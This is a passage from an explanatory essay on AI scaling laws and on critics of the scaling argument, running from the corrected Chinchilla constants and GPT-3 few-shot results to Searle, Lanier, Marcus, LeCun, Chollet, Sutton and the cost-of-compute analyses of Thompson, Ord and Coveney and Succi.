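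The published constants turned out to be wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, recovered 240 data points from a chart in the original paper and fitted the formula again. The original constants implied about 70 tokens per parameter, although Chinchilla itself used 20. One of the lead authors of the original paper confirmed the cause: the fitting program had stopped too early. The corrected values are E = 1.82, A = 482, B = 2,085, α = 0.348 and β = 0.366, and they agree with the ratio of 20. Putting the two models into the corrected formula shows where each one loses accuracy:

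| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from limited size | Loss from limited data | Total with E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.05 | 0.13 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.08 | 0.08 | 1.97 |

The totals differ by just over 1%, but the exam scores differ by 7.6 percentage points, a gap that could not be predicted from the difference in totals.

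More recent work treats the ratio of 20 training tokens per parameter as a useful rule with a narrow purpose. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) traces the ratio's stability to the near equality of the fitted exponents α and β. With Besiroglu and colleagues' values, a thousandfold increase in compute would lower the ratio by only about 16%, and the fit is too uncertain to show whether it changes at all. The textbook-style account in *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes 20 as an empirical calibration that does not follow cleanly from the fitted coefficients. It adds that developers now train small models on far more text than the rule recommends. Such a model takes more compute to train than the compute-optimal model with the same loss, but a developer who expects heavy use saves more compute on inference than the extra training requires.

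### From lower loss to new abilities

None of these formulas contains a term for reasoning or arithmetic. To get from a falling loss to new abilities, advocates of scaling need an argument, which Branwen calls the pretraining thesis. It has four premises:

1. The loss will keep falling as developers add compute, parameters and data.
2. Once a model has learned spelling, grammar and common phrases, much of its remaining error lies where good prediction takes the skills that produced the text.
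3. Training removes this error by building those skills into the network.
4. The model can use the skills on tasks that people give it.

Scaling laws bear directly on the claim that the loss will keep falling. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced GPT-3, extended the measured trend over a further hundredfold range of compute and found at most a slight departure from it. Amodei said in 2026 that this kind of training was still bringing gains, though he gave no figures. Predicting that the trend will continue is still an extrapolation. Kaplan and colleagues had no theory to explain their laws, and the loss cannot fall below the floor E.

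Branwen supports the claim about remaining error by tracking a model's loss, measured in bits per character, during training. An untrained model needs 8 bits for each character. Learning how common each letter is reduces this to about 5, and learning which words exist reduces it to 3 or 4. At around 2, the sentences begin to make sense. He estimates that people reach about 0.7. The gap between a good model and a person then consists of many rare mistakes about who is alive, what a freezer does to ice cream, or where an argument is heading.

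It is hard to deny that a model would need to calculate and reason to predict text perfectly. The web is full of sums and proofs that appear nowhere else, and nobody can reliably predict the end of an unseen calculation without working it out. But real models stop at a higher loss, and the argument doesn't establish which skills they will have by then. A skill can also reduce the loss very little. A model that picks "he" or "she" at random loses one bit per choice, or about 0.014 bits per character in one of Branwen's 73-character example sentences. A model could therefore gain an important skill while its average loss hardly fell, and it could lower its loss just as much by memorising more product names.

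Scaling laws do not establish whether training removes the error by building skills. Kaplan and colleagues acknowledged this, calling for research into whether a lower loss brings better performance on language tasks. They compared the loss to economic growth, whose smooth total does not show which technologies lie behind it. Branwen's case that training does build skills rests on a conjecture about storage. A network can memorise tens of thousands of sums in the space that a general method of addition would take up, so memorising is more compact at first. But the web contains far too many sums to store, so the general method eventually becomes the more compact way to predict them, and the network may switch to it.

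Branwen listed the ways scaling could have failed. There might not have been enough text, the models might have needed to be impossibly large, or they might have absorbed facts without learning to reason. He thought GPT-3 had largely resolved these doubts.

### GPT-3 and learning from examples

GPT-3 bears mainly on the claims about building skills and using them. Brown and colleagues trained eight models, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, on 300 billion tokens each, then tested them without further training. In the few-shot setting, the prompt contains worked examples of a task, typically 10 to 100, followed by a new case for the model to complete. No parameters change, so any learning from the examples happens while the model processes the prompt. Nobody had trained the models specifically to do this, but web text contains many lists and repeated patterns, and a model that detects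 the pattern predicts the next item better.

On Natural Questions, a test of factual knowledge, GPT-2 scored 4%, while GPT-3 scored 14.6% with instructions alone and 29.9% with examples. On CoQA, a test with a series of questions about each passage, GPT-2 scored 55, while GPT-3 scored 81.5 without examples and 85.0 with them. CoQA scores range from 0 to 100 and measure overlap with the correct answer. The two models also differ in their training data and some design details, so the gains cannot be attributed to size alone.

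The eight GPT-3 models make a cleaner comparison because they were trained on the same data. One of their tests was LAMBADA, in which a model reads a paragraph and supplies the missing last word. Without examples, a model may continue the sentence instead of ending it. Examples with a blank at the end can show that the answer is a single word. Several such examples raised the largest model's score from 76.2% to 86.4% but lowered the smallest model's by almost 20 points. With them, the version with 2.7 billion parameters beat the previous record of 68.0%, held by a model with 17 billion. A single example made every model do worse than no example. Several examples helped only the larger models, and across most tasks the benefit grew with size.

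This is good evidence that a lower loss can bring a useful ability that the developers did not train for directly. Measured in the same units, the loss fell by about a quarter between GPT-2 and GPT-3, from about 2.3 to 1.73. Branwen thought it had roughly halved, but he seems to have compared a figure in bits with one in natural-logarithm units. The smaller fall makes the change in ability look even larger relative to the change in loss.

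Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a new task from the examples in a prompt or recognises one it met in training. A programming error left some test questions in the training text, although their checks suggested this made little difference to most scores. Even the largest model did poorly on some tests of reading comprehension and of whether one sentence follows from another.

Size alone did not guarantee further gains either. Hoffmann and colleagues compared three large models on Natural Questions with 64 examples in the prompt:

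| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 175 billion | 300 billion | 29.9% |
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 28.2% |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 35.5% |

GPT-3 and Gopher learned from different collections of text, so the small gap between them means little. Chinchilla's lead over Gopher is more informative because those two models used similar data and about the same compute.

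Developers have since added a stage of reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training reinforces the behavior that earns a reward. Amodei told Patel that scores on mathematics contests and many other tasks rise in proportion to the logarithm of training time. Results like these measure ability directly instead of inferring it from the loss, but only on the kinds of task that developers chose to train. Patel pointed out that nobody has published a scaling law for this stage comparable to the earlier ones. Drawing on Sutton's later criticism of language models, he also asked why companies build special training exercises for spreadsheets and web browsers if the models can learn on the job. Amodei replied that the exercises, like the varied text used to train GPT-2, are meant to be broad enough for the model to cope with tasks it wasn't trained on.

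The essay *larger language models may disappoint you [or, an eternally unfinished draft]*, posted on the forum LessWrong after GPT-3, predicted that bigger models would not be smart in any way that GPT-3 was not. It also predicted that they would produce text that sounded like abstract reasoning but achieved little. Models' performance in programming is evidence against this. Amodei said in 2025 that models would soon write 90% of the lines of code, and he reports that this has happened at Anthropic and at some other companies. However, he calls lines of code a very weak measure of productivity. These models were also trained with reinforcement learning, so their success doesn't show how much they would have improved from a lower loss on text alone.

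## The argument that faster machines are not enough

Most of Kurzweil's critics accepted that computers would keep getting faster but doubted that anyone could infer from this when a machine would match a human mind. The psychologist Steven Pinker wrote in the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2008 that sheer processing power is not "a pixie dust that magically solves all your problems". He added that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely, and recalled the domed cities and jet packs of his childhood that never arrived. A related argument, which goes back to the writer Vernor Vinge, is that a dog would be unlikely to play chess even if it thought faster.

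The dog analogy fairly describes an old program on a new machine, which does the same things sooner. Extra training compute, however, changes the program's parameters. Training a larger network for longer produces a different program, and the analogy doesn't settle what that program can do. Pinker's examples also differ from Kurzweil's case, because nobody had decades of data on the falling price of jet packs. Kurzweil had such data for computers, though he had no comparable data for intelligence.

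### Dreyfus and Searle

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, a critic of AI since the 1960s, thought researchers misread their own successes. He took the idea of a "first step fallacy" from the logician Yehoshua Bar-Hillel. The fallacy is to treat limited early success as a sign of reaching the goal, when a serious obstacle may lie ahead that the early steps never touched. Dreyfus believed that AI researchers in the 1960s had met such an obstacle because they tried to build intelligence out of explicit features, rules and representations. By 2012 he was making the same complaint about the excitement over the singularity.

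In *One Half of an Argument* (2001), Kurzweil replied to this kind of criticism that sceptics can dismiss every achievement by pointing to a goal that nobody has reached yet. The criticism and the reply are both reasonable, and choosing between them requires measuring how far machines still are from human-level ability. A falling loss shows that a model is improving, but it doesn't measure that distance, because nobody knows which loss, if any, corresponds to that level.

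Arguments like Dreyfus's can fail too, because a method with limits is sometimes still good enough to reach the goal. On one reading of his early work, he predicted that clever search on newer, faster machines could not produce a chess champion, and Deep Blue refuted that. His original diagnosis also fits language models poorly, since nobody writes their rules by hand.

The philosopher John Searle reviewed Kurzweil's book *The Age of Spiritual Machines* in The New York Review of Books in 1999, under the title *I Married a Computer*. For the sake of argument, Searle granted that computers would do everything Kurzweil predicted, but he denied that this would make them conscious or give them any understanding.

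Searle asks the reader to imagine a man who doesn't know chess, locked in a room with a rule book. People pass him symbols that, unknown to him, stand for positions on a board. He looks up what to do and passes other symbols back. If the book is good enough he wins, and people outside conclude that he understands chess, although he doesn't. Searle argues that a computer running the same program has only the symbols and rules that the man has, so it doesn't understand chess either, and faster hardware would only shuffle the symbols faster. He adds that a simulation of a brain need not be conscious, just as a perfect computer simulation of a stomach would not digest a pizza.

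Kurzweil replied in a letter, which The New York Review of Books printed with Searle's answer. He wrote that the man is only the central processor and that the understanding belongs to the whole system of program and notes, just as Kurzweil understands English although none of his neurons do. He also said he was describing machines that do the brain's work, as an artificial stomach could digest a real pizza. Searle answered that if the man cannot get from the symbols to their meaning, neither can the whole computer. He added that "functionally equivalent" can mean producing the same behaviour or the same conscious states, and that a pocket calculator is equivalent to a person only in the first sense.

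Test scores could not decide this exchange, because Searle had already accepted that machines could score well. He even allowed that machines may be called more intelligent than people in a sense that depends on their users, since they produce better results. The dispute over compute is about intelligence in that sense. Searle's argument is therefore no reason to expect progress in programming or mathematics to stop, and that progress is not evidence against his claim about understanding.

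One of his supporting arguments does concern capability. He dismissed neural networks because a symbol-manipulating machine can carry out any computation that a network can. This is true in principle, but he left out how people would find the right program. Training a network is a way to find programs that nobody knows how to write.

### Lanier on software that falls behind

In *One Half a Manifesto*, Jaron Lanier (2000), a computer scientist and virtual reality pioneer, attacked the belief that Moore's law would improve the quality of information systems along with their speed. His laptop was far faster and had far more capacity than the one he had owned ten years earlier, but it had to run overnight to index his files for searching, which had taken the old machine about an hour.

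Lanier gives several causes. Many programs take more than twice as long when their data double. Suppose a program's running time grows with the square of the amount of data, and the data and the processor's speed both double. The computer then does four times as much work at twice the speed, so the job takes twice as long. After five such doublings, a one-hour job takes 32 hours. Parts of a machine also improve at different rates. In Lanier's laptop, disk size had grown faster than the speed of the connection to the disk, which created a bottleneck.

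Lanier's main complaint was that software is brittle. It "breaks before it bends", he wrote, and large programs accumulate old code whose parts fit together badly. Programmers under time pressure make this worse by choosing quick fixes, and faster processors add to the pressure because companies revise their products more often. He saw no evidence that Moore's law was steep enough to overcome these problems "without additional unforeseen intellectual achievements".

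Kurzweil called this "engineer's pessimism" and invited Lanier to try working on a fifteen-year-old computer. He argued that programs respond slowly because users keep demanding more from them. He also denied that complex software has to be brittle, citing the programs that land aircraft and monitor hospital patients. His example of progress in software was speech recognition. In 1985, a $5,000 program recognized 1,000 words, needed three hours of training and could not handle continuous speech. By 2001, a $50 program recognized 100,000 words, needed five minutes of training and could handle continuous speech. But the later program also ran on much faster machines, so the example doesn't show how much of the gain came from better software.

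Kurzweil estimated that programmers' productivity doubled about every six years, while the price-performance of processors doubled every year. His evidence on productivity came from his own company, where three or four people did in a few months what had taken a dozen or more people at least a year 25 years earlier. If "a few months" means three, the work fell from about 144 person-months to about ten, so productivity doubled about every six and a half years. At Kurzweil's estimated rates, productivity would rise less than thirtyfold between 2001 and 2030, while processors' price-performance would rise about 500-million-fold.

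Better programming tools could therefore never have closed the gap, and Kurzweil didn't rely on them. He expected the hardware for human-level intelligence by 2020 and the software around 2030, mostly because he thought researchers would have detailed models of the brain's several hundred regions within thirty years. He also used the brain to answer Lanier's point about running times. Its connections work at least ten million times more slowly than electronic circuits, yet it recognises faces and speech in real time, so there must be methods whose running times don't explode. This doesn't show that anyone can find them soon.

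Lanier had anticipated the hope that one fast-changing layer of software, such as a growing neural network, would improve everything else. He argued that in every example he knew, layers that change quickly can make only small changes. Germs, for example, adapt quickly to new drugs but would take a very long time to evolve into owls. Kurzweil replied that neural networks and other self-organising methods can become more complex without the brittleness of programmed rules, and that their behaviour often surprises their designers.

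Language models are evidence for Kurzweil's view on this point. Training can turn the same initial network into a translator or a programmer with little change to the training code. Lanier's general conclusion is harder to refute because he allowed for unforeseen intellectual achievements, and the transformer could count as one.

### Allen, Greaves and the complexity brake

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), Paul Allen and Mark Greaves accepted that a singularity might happen one day but thought it would be "a very long time coming". They argued that running existing software faster would not be enough. People would need much more capable programs, and writing those would first require a scientific understanding of human cognition. In their view, the timing therefore depended on the pace of science. AI Impacts' outline of their argument, *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*, lists the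 ways the software might be developed and the reasons for doubting each.

Brain science would have to speed up enormously for researchers to work out how the brain produces thought by 2045, Kurzweil's date for the singularity, and Allen and Greaves saw no sign that it was doing so. They wrote that insight comes irregularly and that a new theory can make scientists re-evaluate what they thought they had settled. One example is the discovery of neuroplasticity, the brain's ability to rewire itself.

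Researchers might instead copy a brain from detailed scans. Allen and Greaves objected that a scan shows the brain's structure, but a working copy also requires knowledge of how each part behaves. The writer Lincoln Cannon (2011) disagreed, arguing in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand* that scanning lets people simulate systems they do not understand. People could perhaps simulate a brain without understanding it as a whole, but they would still need to know how its parts behave, as Allen and Greaves argued, because a simulation needs rules for how its components change from one moment to the next.

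The remaining route is to build an intelligent system from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought AI research was far from doing this and was not improving exponentially. Allen's example was Watson, the IBM program that won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011. The science writer Matt Ridley summarized the criticism as being that Watson's knowledge was brittle and confined to its domain.

All of these doubts involve what Allen and Greaves called the complexity brake. As scientists go deeper into a natural system, they need more specialised knowledge to describe it, and their theories have to become more complicated. The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes their argument that the brain is getting harder to understand as people learn more about it, because they find more variation among its neurons each time they look more closely.

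Allen and Greaves described the brake only in words, but a simple model shows how much depends on its strength. Let U be the understanding of cognition, E the research effort and D the difficulty of the next piece of understanding:

dU/dt = E/D

Suppose that effort doubles every year. If difficulty grows with the cube of U, understanding still grows exponentially in the long run, doubling every four years. If difficulty doubles with every fixed addition to U, understanding grows by only a fixed amount each year. In both cases understanding grows more slowly than effort, but it keeps growing. Whether it grows enough by 2045 depends on how sharply difficulty rises and how much is left to understand. AI Impacts makes a similar criticism, arguing that without comparable measures of progress in neuroscience and AI, slow progress towards a distant goal does not show that the goal will be missed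 by a particular date.

Kurzweil answered a week later in *Kurzweil responds* (2011), complaining that Allen and Greaves seemed not to have read his 2005 book. *Ray Kurzweil vs. Paul Allen* (2011), a post on the blog Al Fin, sets long extracts from the two essays side by side. Allen and Greaves had objected that the law of accelerating returns is not a physical law and will work only until it doesn't. Kurzweil compared it with thermodynamics, in which nobody can predict the path of one molecule but the behaviour of the gas is highly predictable. The comparison is weaker than he suggests, because a gas has so many molecules moving at random that their deviations cancel out, whereas technology projects are far fewer, copy one another and compete for the same money. The case for the trend therefore has to come from the record of prices.

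Kurzweil also used the size of the genome to argue against the idea that every structure in the brain is unique. Specifying each one separately would take hundreds of trillions of bytes, far more than the genome holds, so the brain must repeat structures on a large scale. He estimated that the cortex contains about a billion pattern-recognising units. Although the genome's size limits how long the brain's design can be, the design could still be hard to work out, because a short program can behave in ways that take years to understand.

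To show that software was also improving, Kurzweil cited a result in linear programming, a method for finding the best plan under a set of constraints. Solving one benchmark planning problem would have taken 82 years in 1988 but took about a minute in 2003, an improvement of about 43 million times. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. The algorithmic gain alone is equivalent to doubling the speed roughly every year, whereas he had estimated that programmers' productivity doubled every six years. This is strong evidence against a general claim that software lags behind hardware. It is weaker evidence against Allen and Greaves, because mathematicians could already state the planning problem exactly and check the answer, which nobody could do for human cognition.

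The Al Fin post objected that Kurzweil seems to assume that because difficult problems have been solved in the past, all future ones will be too. But Kurzweil wrote in his reply that much of AI had progressed without significant insight into how the brain performs similar functions, and that remark has held up well.

Later language models count most directly against the premise that advanced software needs a prior science of cognition. Their developers had no such science. They chose a network design, a training objective and a large body of text, and the resulting systems can write programs, translate and answer questions in many fields. Allen and Greaves may still be right that a machine equal to people in every respect needs more, but their premise no longer holds for these broad abilities. For the same reason, their doubt about building a system from scratch looks too strong.

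The complexity brake may still describe neuroscience correctly, since AI can advance despite slow progress in neuroscience if it doesn't depend on it. Language models don't refute the opening premise that hardware needs software either, because the transformer and its training methods are software that people had to invent. These models support Kurzweil's forecast less than they might seem to. In 2001 he called reverse engineering the brain a critical source of knowledge for AI, though not the only route to AI, and the developers of language models largely did without it.

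### What today's critics say scale cannot supply

Present-day critics of scaling accept that trained networks work, but they argue that more of the same training will not produce artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can match people across intellectual work. In a survey for the 2025 presidential panel of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), 76% of respondents thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI. The survey had 475 respondents, most of them academics.

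That figure records opinion in early 2025, and it is hard to interpret because "current approaches" has no fixed meaning. A respondent thinking of larger models trained to predict text might answer differently from one who included reinforcement learning and tools. The question was also only about AGI, and someone can expect scaling to produce many new abilities but not AGI.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus thinks scale cannot make neural networks reliable. In his 2022 essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall*, he argued that networks which learn statistical patterns write fluently but don't reason dependably or represent facts reliably, and that scaling laws are observations which may stop holding. He favours hybrid systems that combine neural networks with explicit symbols and rules.

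In 2022 Marcus offered a bet that would test his view of the timing. He would lose if an AI could do at least three of these five tasks by 2029: follow a film, answer questions about a novel, cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, write 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turn published mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. The tasks are clear tests of ability, but they don't test his claim about scale well because the bet allows any method. A language model that used a symbolic proof checker could pass the proof task, for example, but it would be the kind of hybrid he recommends.

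Yann LeCun, who helped develop modern neural networks and was Meta's chief AI scientist for many years, attributes the problem to the training data and the task. He argues that people learn how objects move and what their own actions will cause mostly by watching and acting, and that text leaves much of this out. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has received about 10¹⁵ bytes through the eyes, at 20 megabytes per second. He puts the text used to train a large language model at roughly 2 × 10¹³ bytes, about a fiftieth as much. LeCun wants systems that learn a "world model", an internal model of how situations develop, and use it to plan.

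The comparison counts raw signals, but much of what the eye sees repeats from one moment to the next, so the difference in useful information may be much smaller. LeCun has also argued that a model which writes one token at a time must drift away from correct answers, because each token carries some risk of error and the risks compound. This is the pⁿ calculation again, and it assumes that the model never notices or repairs a mistake. His argument about data is stronger. If a system trained mainly on text coped with unfamiliar physical situations as well as a young child does, that would count heavily against it.

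François Chollet, the software engineer who created the ARC puzzles, thinks benchmarks usually measure the wrong thing. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he distinguishes skill at a task from the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. Measuring that efficiency requires accounting for what the system knew at the start, how much experience it received and how far the new task differs from the old ones. A developer with unlimited data can train a system to almost any level of skill, so a high score alone is weak evidence of intelligence in Chollet's sense. In an ARC puzzle, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, infers the rule that turns one grid in each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid.

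Chollet has changed his assessment of particular systems in response to results. When OpenAI's o3 model did well on the original puzzles in December 2024, he called it a genuine breakthrough in adapting to new tasks. He added that giving GPT-4 more compute could not have produced the same result, because o3 worked differently, using compute to reason before it answered. On his account, the result counted against a fixed limit on AI but not against his view of brute-force scaling. He says AGI will have arrived when people can no longer devise tasks that are easy for ordinary humans but hard for machines. A better way to test his claim about scale would be to give larger versions of one model the same few examples of an unfamiliar task. If the larger versions needed steadily fewer of those examples, with no change of method, scale would be making learning more efficient, which he says it cannot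 do.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence, reached a similar conclusion after years of work on scaling. In November 2025 he told Dwarkesh Patel that 2020 to 2025 had been an age of scaling and that the field was returning to an age of research, this time with big computers. He said that the supply of training text is finite and that he did not believe another hundredfold increase in scale would transform everything. His main concern was that models generalise far worse than people. A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, while a model that scores well on hard tests may fix one programming error, introduce a second, and then bring back the first when asked to fix the second.

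Three months later, Amodei reported that training on text still brought gains. This doesn't contradict Sutskever, who also expected improvement. Sutskever would be wrong if another large increase in scale, with essentially the same method, closed most of the gap between how well models and people generalise. Both men have a commercial interest in their forecasts, because Sutskever's company depends on new research ideas and Amodei's on selling large models.

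Sutton's later position is the most surprising, since advocates of scaling often cite his *The Bitter Lesson*. In September 2025 he told Patel that language models learn to imitate what people would say, which differs from learning to predict what will happen. He argued that they have no goal in the outside world that would make one answer better than another, and that they don't keep learning from the results of their actions while people use them. He was unsure whether they are an example of the bitter lesson, because they use enormous amounts of computation but also depend on a vast store of human knowledge. He expects systems that learn from their own experience to overtake them.

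Patel replied that imitation could give a model a good starting point for learning from experience, and he cited the success of language models trained with reinforcement learning at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton thought mathematics was a special case, because a system can work out the consequences of a step by calculation, which it cannot do in the empirical world. He also said that researchers who start from human knowledge tend to get locked into it, even when they could in principle add a more scalable method later. Researchers could test Sutton's prediction by giving a language model and a system trained without human text the same growing amount of experience in an unfamiliar environment. The prediction would fail if the language model kept its lead however much experience both received.

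## The argument that each gain costs exponentially more

Some critics accept that larger models keep improving but doubt that anyone can go on paying for the improvement. Their argument starts from a logarithm. Let A be a system's ability on some scale and C the compute it uses. If each doubling of compute adds a points, then

A = a log₂ C

If compute starts at C₀ and doubles every d years, it reaches C₀ × 2^(t/d) after t years, so

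A = a log₂ C₀ + (a/d)t

Ability rises by a/d points a year, so it rises half as fast if each doubling takes twice as long.

Kurzweil and his critics can both accept that each gain in ability takes exponentially more computing. On Kurzweil's curve, the doubling time of computing power keeps shrinking, so ability would still accelerate. A critic who expects the doubling time to lengthen would predict slower progress from the same equation.

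Compute grows when chips improve and when developers spend more, and the doublings from each source add up. Epoch AI estimates that training compute for leading language models has doubled about 2.3 times a year, and that the performance a dollar buys has doubled about 0.6 times a year. Under this model, ability would rise at about a quarter of its recent pace if budgets and training times stopped growing.

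### Five fields that depend on computing power

A logarithmic relationship also appears outside language models. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022) collected records of systems' performance and computing power use in five fields. For each field, they fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power and calculated how much of the variation in performance the line accounts for.

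| Field | Measure of performance | Data points | Variation explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | 31 | 88% |
| Go | Elo rating | 104 | 49% |
| Weather, 3 to 7 days ahead | Temperature error | 18 to 22 | 73% to 94% |
| Protein folding | Match to the real structure | 5 | 87% |
| Oil exploration at BP | Share of successful wells | 33 | 85% |

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) increased the computing power of its weather forecasting machines by roughly half every year. The average error in its three-day temperature forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017. On a line fitted to the data, each tenfold increase in computing power reduces the error by a third of a degree, and at NOAA's rate of growth a tenfold increase takes almost six years. Reducing the error from 3.0°F to 2.0°F would take about a thousand times the computing power. One reason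 such gains need so much more computing power is that forecasting programs divide the atmosphere into blocks, and halving a block's size in all three directions takes about eight times as much computation.

Computing power and forecasts improved together for decades, as did satellites and forecasting methods. Two quantities that both change steadily over time will fit a line well, so the percentages in the table are easy to overread. The 94%, for example, is not the share of the improvement that would have been lost without faster machines. Thompson and colleagues also count the changes in algorithms needed to use extra computing power as part of its effect. Engineers' own tests give them better evidence of cause and effect. For example, NOAA can let a forecast that normally has to finish in one hour run for two, to see whether a machine twice as fast would be worth buying.

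In oil exploration, the problem got harder as the easy sites ran out. Ten times the computing power raised BP's success rate in exploratory offshore drilling by about 43 percentage points, but with computing power held constant, the rate fell by 14 points a year. BP therefore had to multiply its computing power by ten about every three years to keep its success rate level. This estimate is shaky because the team had to drop three other oil companies for lack of good data.

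Thompson and three other researchers had applied similar reasoning to neural networks two years earlier. *The Computational Limits of Deep Learning* (2020) warned that, if current trends continued, computing costs would soon make important benchmark goals unattainable and push the field towards more efficient methods. That warning was premature for language models, whose developers have since raised training compute about fivefold a year. Developers did find more efficient methods, as Chinchilla's lead over Gopher shows, but within deep learning.

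### What a lower loss costs

For language models, critics usually start from Kaplan and colleagues' finding that loss is proportional to compute raised to the power of −0.05. To reduce the loss to a fraction r of its present value, a developer needs r^(−20) times the compute. The table also shows a more favourable exponent of 0.1, close to what Kaplan and colleagues found for training data.

| Reduction in loss | Resources at exponent 0.05 | Resources at exponent 0.1 |
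|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.2 times | 1.1 times |
| 10% | 8 times | 3 times |
| 50% | 1 million times | 1,000 times |
| 90% | 10²⁰ times | 10¹⁰ times |

At the recent fivefold annual growth in training compute, a developer would reach a millionfold increase in just under nine years. On a fixed budget, with chips whose performance per dollar doubles every 1.7 years, the same increase would take 34 years. In the nine-year case, performance per dollar would rise only about 30-fold. If the developer made up the rest by spending more, a training run that cost $100 million at the start would cost more than $3 trillion at the end.

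Toby Ord, a senior researcher at Oxford University, bases *The Scaling Paradox* (2025) on this calculation. He defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the 20th power of accuracy, the training data as the 11th, and the number of parameters as the 13th. Computer scientists often treat a problem as tractable if the resources needed to solve it grow as a power of its size, but Ord points out that this power is rarely above 3. He considers AI's progress impressive over time but poor relative to the resources used.

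Weather forecasting suggests that a field can keep improving for a long time even when each gain takes far more computing power than the last. Thompson and colleagues fitted a power law to the error in three-day forecasts and found an exponent below 0.05. By their fit, halving the error would take a few hundred million times the computing power. NOAA still nearly halved it over 45 years, as computing became vastly cheaper.

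Ord also argues that algorithmic progress doesn't improve the way quality scales with resources. He cites an estimate that better algorithms cut the compute needed for a given result to a third each year. In his view, this only lowers a constant, and the next gain still takes exponentially more compute. That is correct at any one moment, but over several years, cutting the requirement to a third every year raises ability as much as tripling compute every year, because both add the same amount to the logarithm of effective compute.

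In *The wall confronting large language models*, Peter Coveney and Sauro Succi (2025) compare language models with scientific simulation. Monte Carlo methods, which estimate a quantity by random sampling, need 100 times as much work to cut error tenfold, and scientists already consider that slow. Coveney and Succi calculate that the same reduction in a language model takes 10¹⁰ times the resources at a scaling exponent of 0.1, and 10²⁰ times at 0.05. They conclude that scaling cannot make language models reliable enough for science. Their example of poor returns is OpenAI's GPT-4.5, which cost users 15 to 30 times as much as GPT-4o. They judged that it wrote better but made no substantial gains in mathematics or science.

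Coveney and Succi's conclusion depends on treating loss as a rate of wrong answers, though they warn that the two are not equivalent. A slightly wrong guess about the next word often does no harm, and pushing the loss too low can make a model worse. The figure of 10²⁰ is therefore for the computing needed to cut loss tenfold, and we can't infer from it how much would be needed to make a tenth as many mistakes in chemistry.

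Hoffmann and colleagues' formula also includes a floor below which loss cannot fall, while Kaplan and colleagues' does not. If a developer divides compute well between model size and text, the loss above that floor falls in proportion to compute raised to the power of −αβ/(α + β), which is about −0.18 with Besiroglu and colleagues' corrected constants. Halving the loss above the floor then takes about 50 times the compute, rather than a million times.

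Succi, Coveney and Hansen (2026), in *On the Smallness of the Large Language Models Scaling Exponents*, argue that a floor doesn't rescue scaling. They write the loss as a fixed part plus a shrinking part:

L = f + (1 − f)N^(−1/3)

N is the quantity of resources, and f is the floor as a share of the loss at N = 1. The floor and the part of the loss above it are equal when N = ((1 − f)/f)³, which is 729 for a floor of 10% and about a million for a floor of 1%. Beyond that point, the floor makes up most of the loss, and the total falls as slowly as it would with a very small exponent.

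The argument holds for the total loss. But if the floor is real unpredictability, even a perfect predictor would have that much loss, so the loss above the floor is a better measure of how much a model still has to learn. Neither figure measures how much computing power a useful gain takes. GPT-3's loss was only about a quarter lower than GPT-2's, but on the same factual questions GPT-2 scored 4% and GPT-3, with examples in its prompt, scored 29.9%.

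Succi and colleagues also describe a possible reason for the small exponents, from work by Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan. Suppose the data vary in k independent ways and a network approximates the pattern in them with many small, straight pieces. Halving the width of every piece takes 2^k times as many pieces and cuts the squared error by a factor of 16, so the error falls as N^(−4/k), where N is the number of pieces. Succi and colleagues put k at around 100 for language models, which gives an exponent of 0.04. If this theory is right, the exponent is small because the data are complex, and a bigger network of the same kind won't raise it.

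### Paying for every answer

A developer can spread the cost of training over millions of users, but not the cost of inference. When OpenAI released o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers, it published charts of the model's scores on a mathematics contest for strong high school students. The scores rose nearly linearly with the logarithm of training compute and of inference compute, so each equal gain in score required multiplying compute by about the same factor. Amodei says the same holds for reinforcement learning, which means this newer kind of training also has diminishing returns.

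In *Inference Scaling and the Log-x Chart*, Ord warns that charts with a logarithmic x-axis can be highly misleading. Suppose a model gains 10 percentage points whenever it does ten times as much reasoning. If an answer costs 10 cents at first, three such gains raise the price to $100. A company might pay that for help with a hard engineering problem, but not for work that a person does cheaply. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Ord gave the example of a task used to test the preview version of OpenAI's o3. He thought that someone on Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs, would do it for less than $5.

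The computer scientist Sara Hooker doubts that more compute reliably improves performance. She asked whether bigger is always better in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024), and in *On the Slow Death of Scaling* she argues that the relation between training compute and performance is highly uncertain and changing fast. According to Dubach's *The Most Expensive Assumption in AI* (2026), she mainly compares newer small models with older large ones. Llama-3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, and Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B despite having 4.5% as many parameters. Dubach adds that she found the same systematic trend in two years of submissions to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of models.

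Hooker's examples compare numbers of parameters, but a small model trained on far more text may still have used a lot of compute. The models also differ in their data and training methods. The comparisons show how much those differences can matter, but they don't rule out that a larger version of Llama-3 would be better. They are more troubling for investors, because a developer who buys a lead by building a larger model may soon lose it to a competitor with a much smaller one.

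### Whether the gains are worth the price

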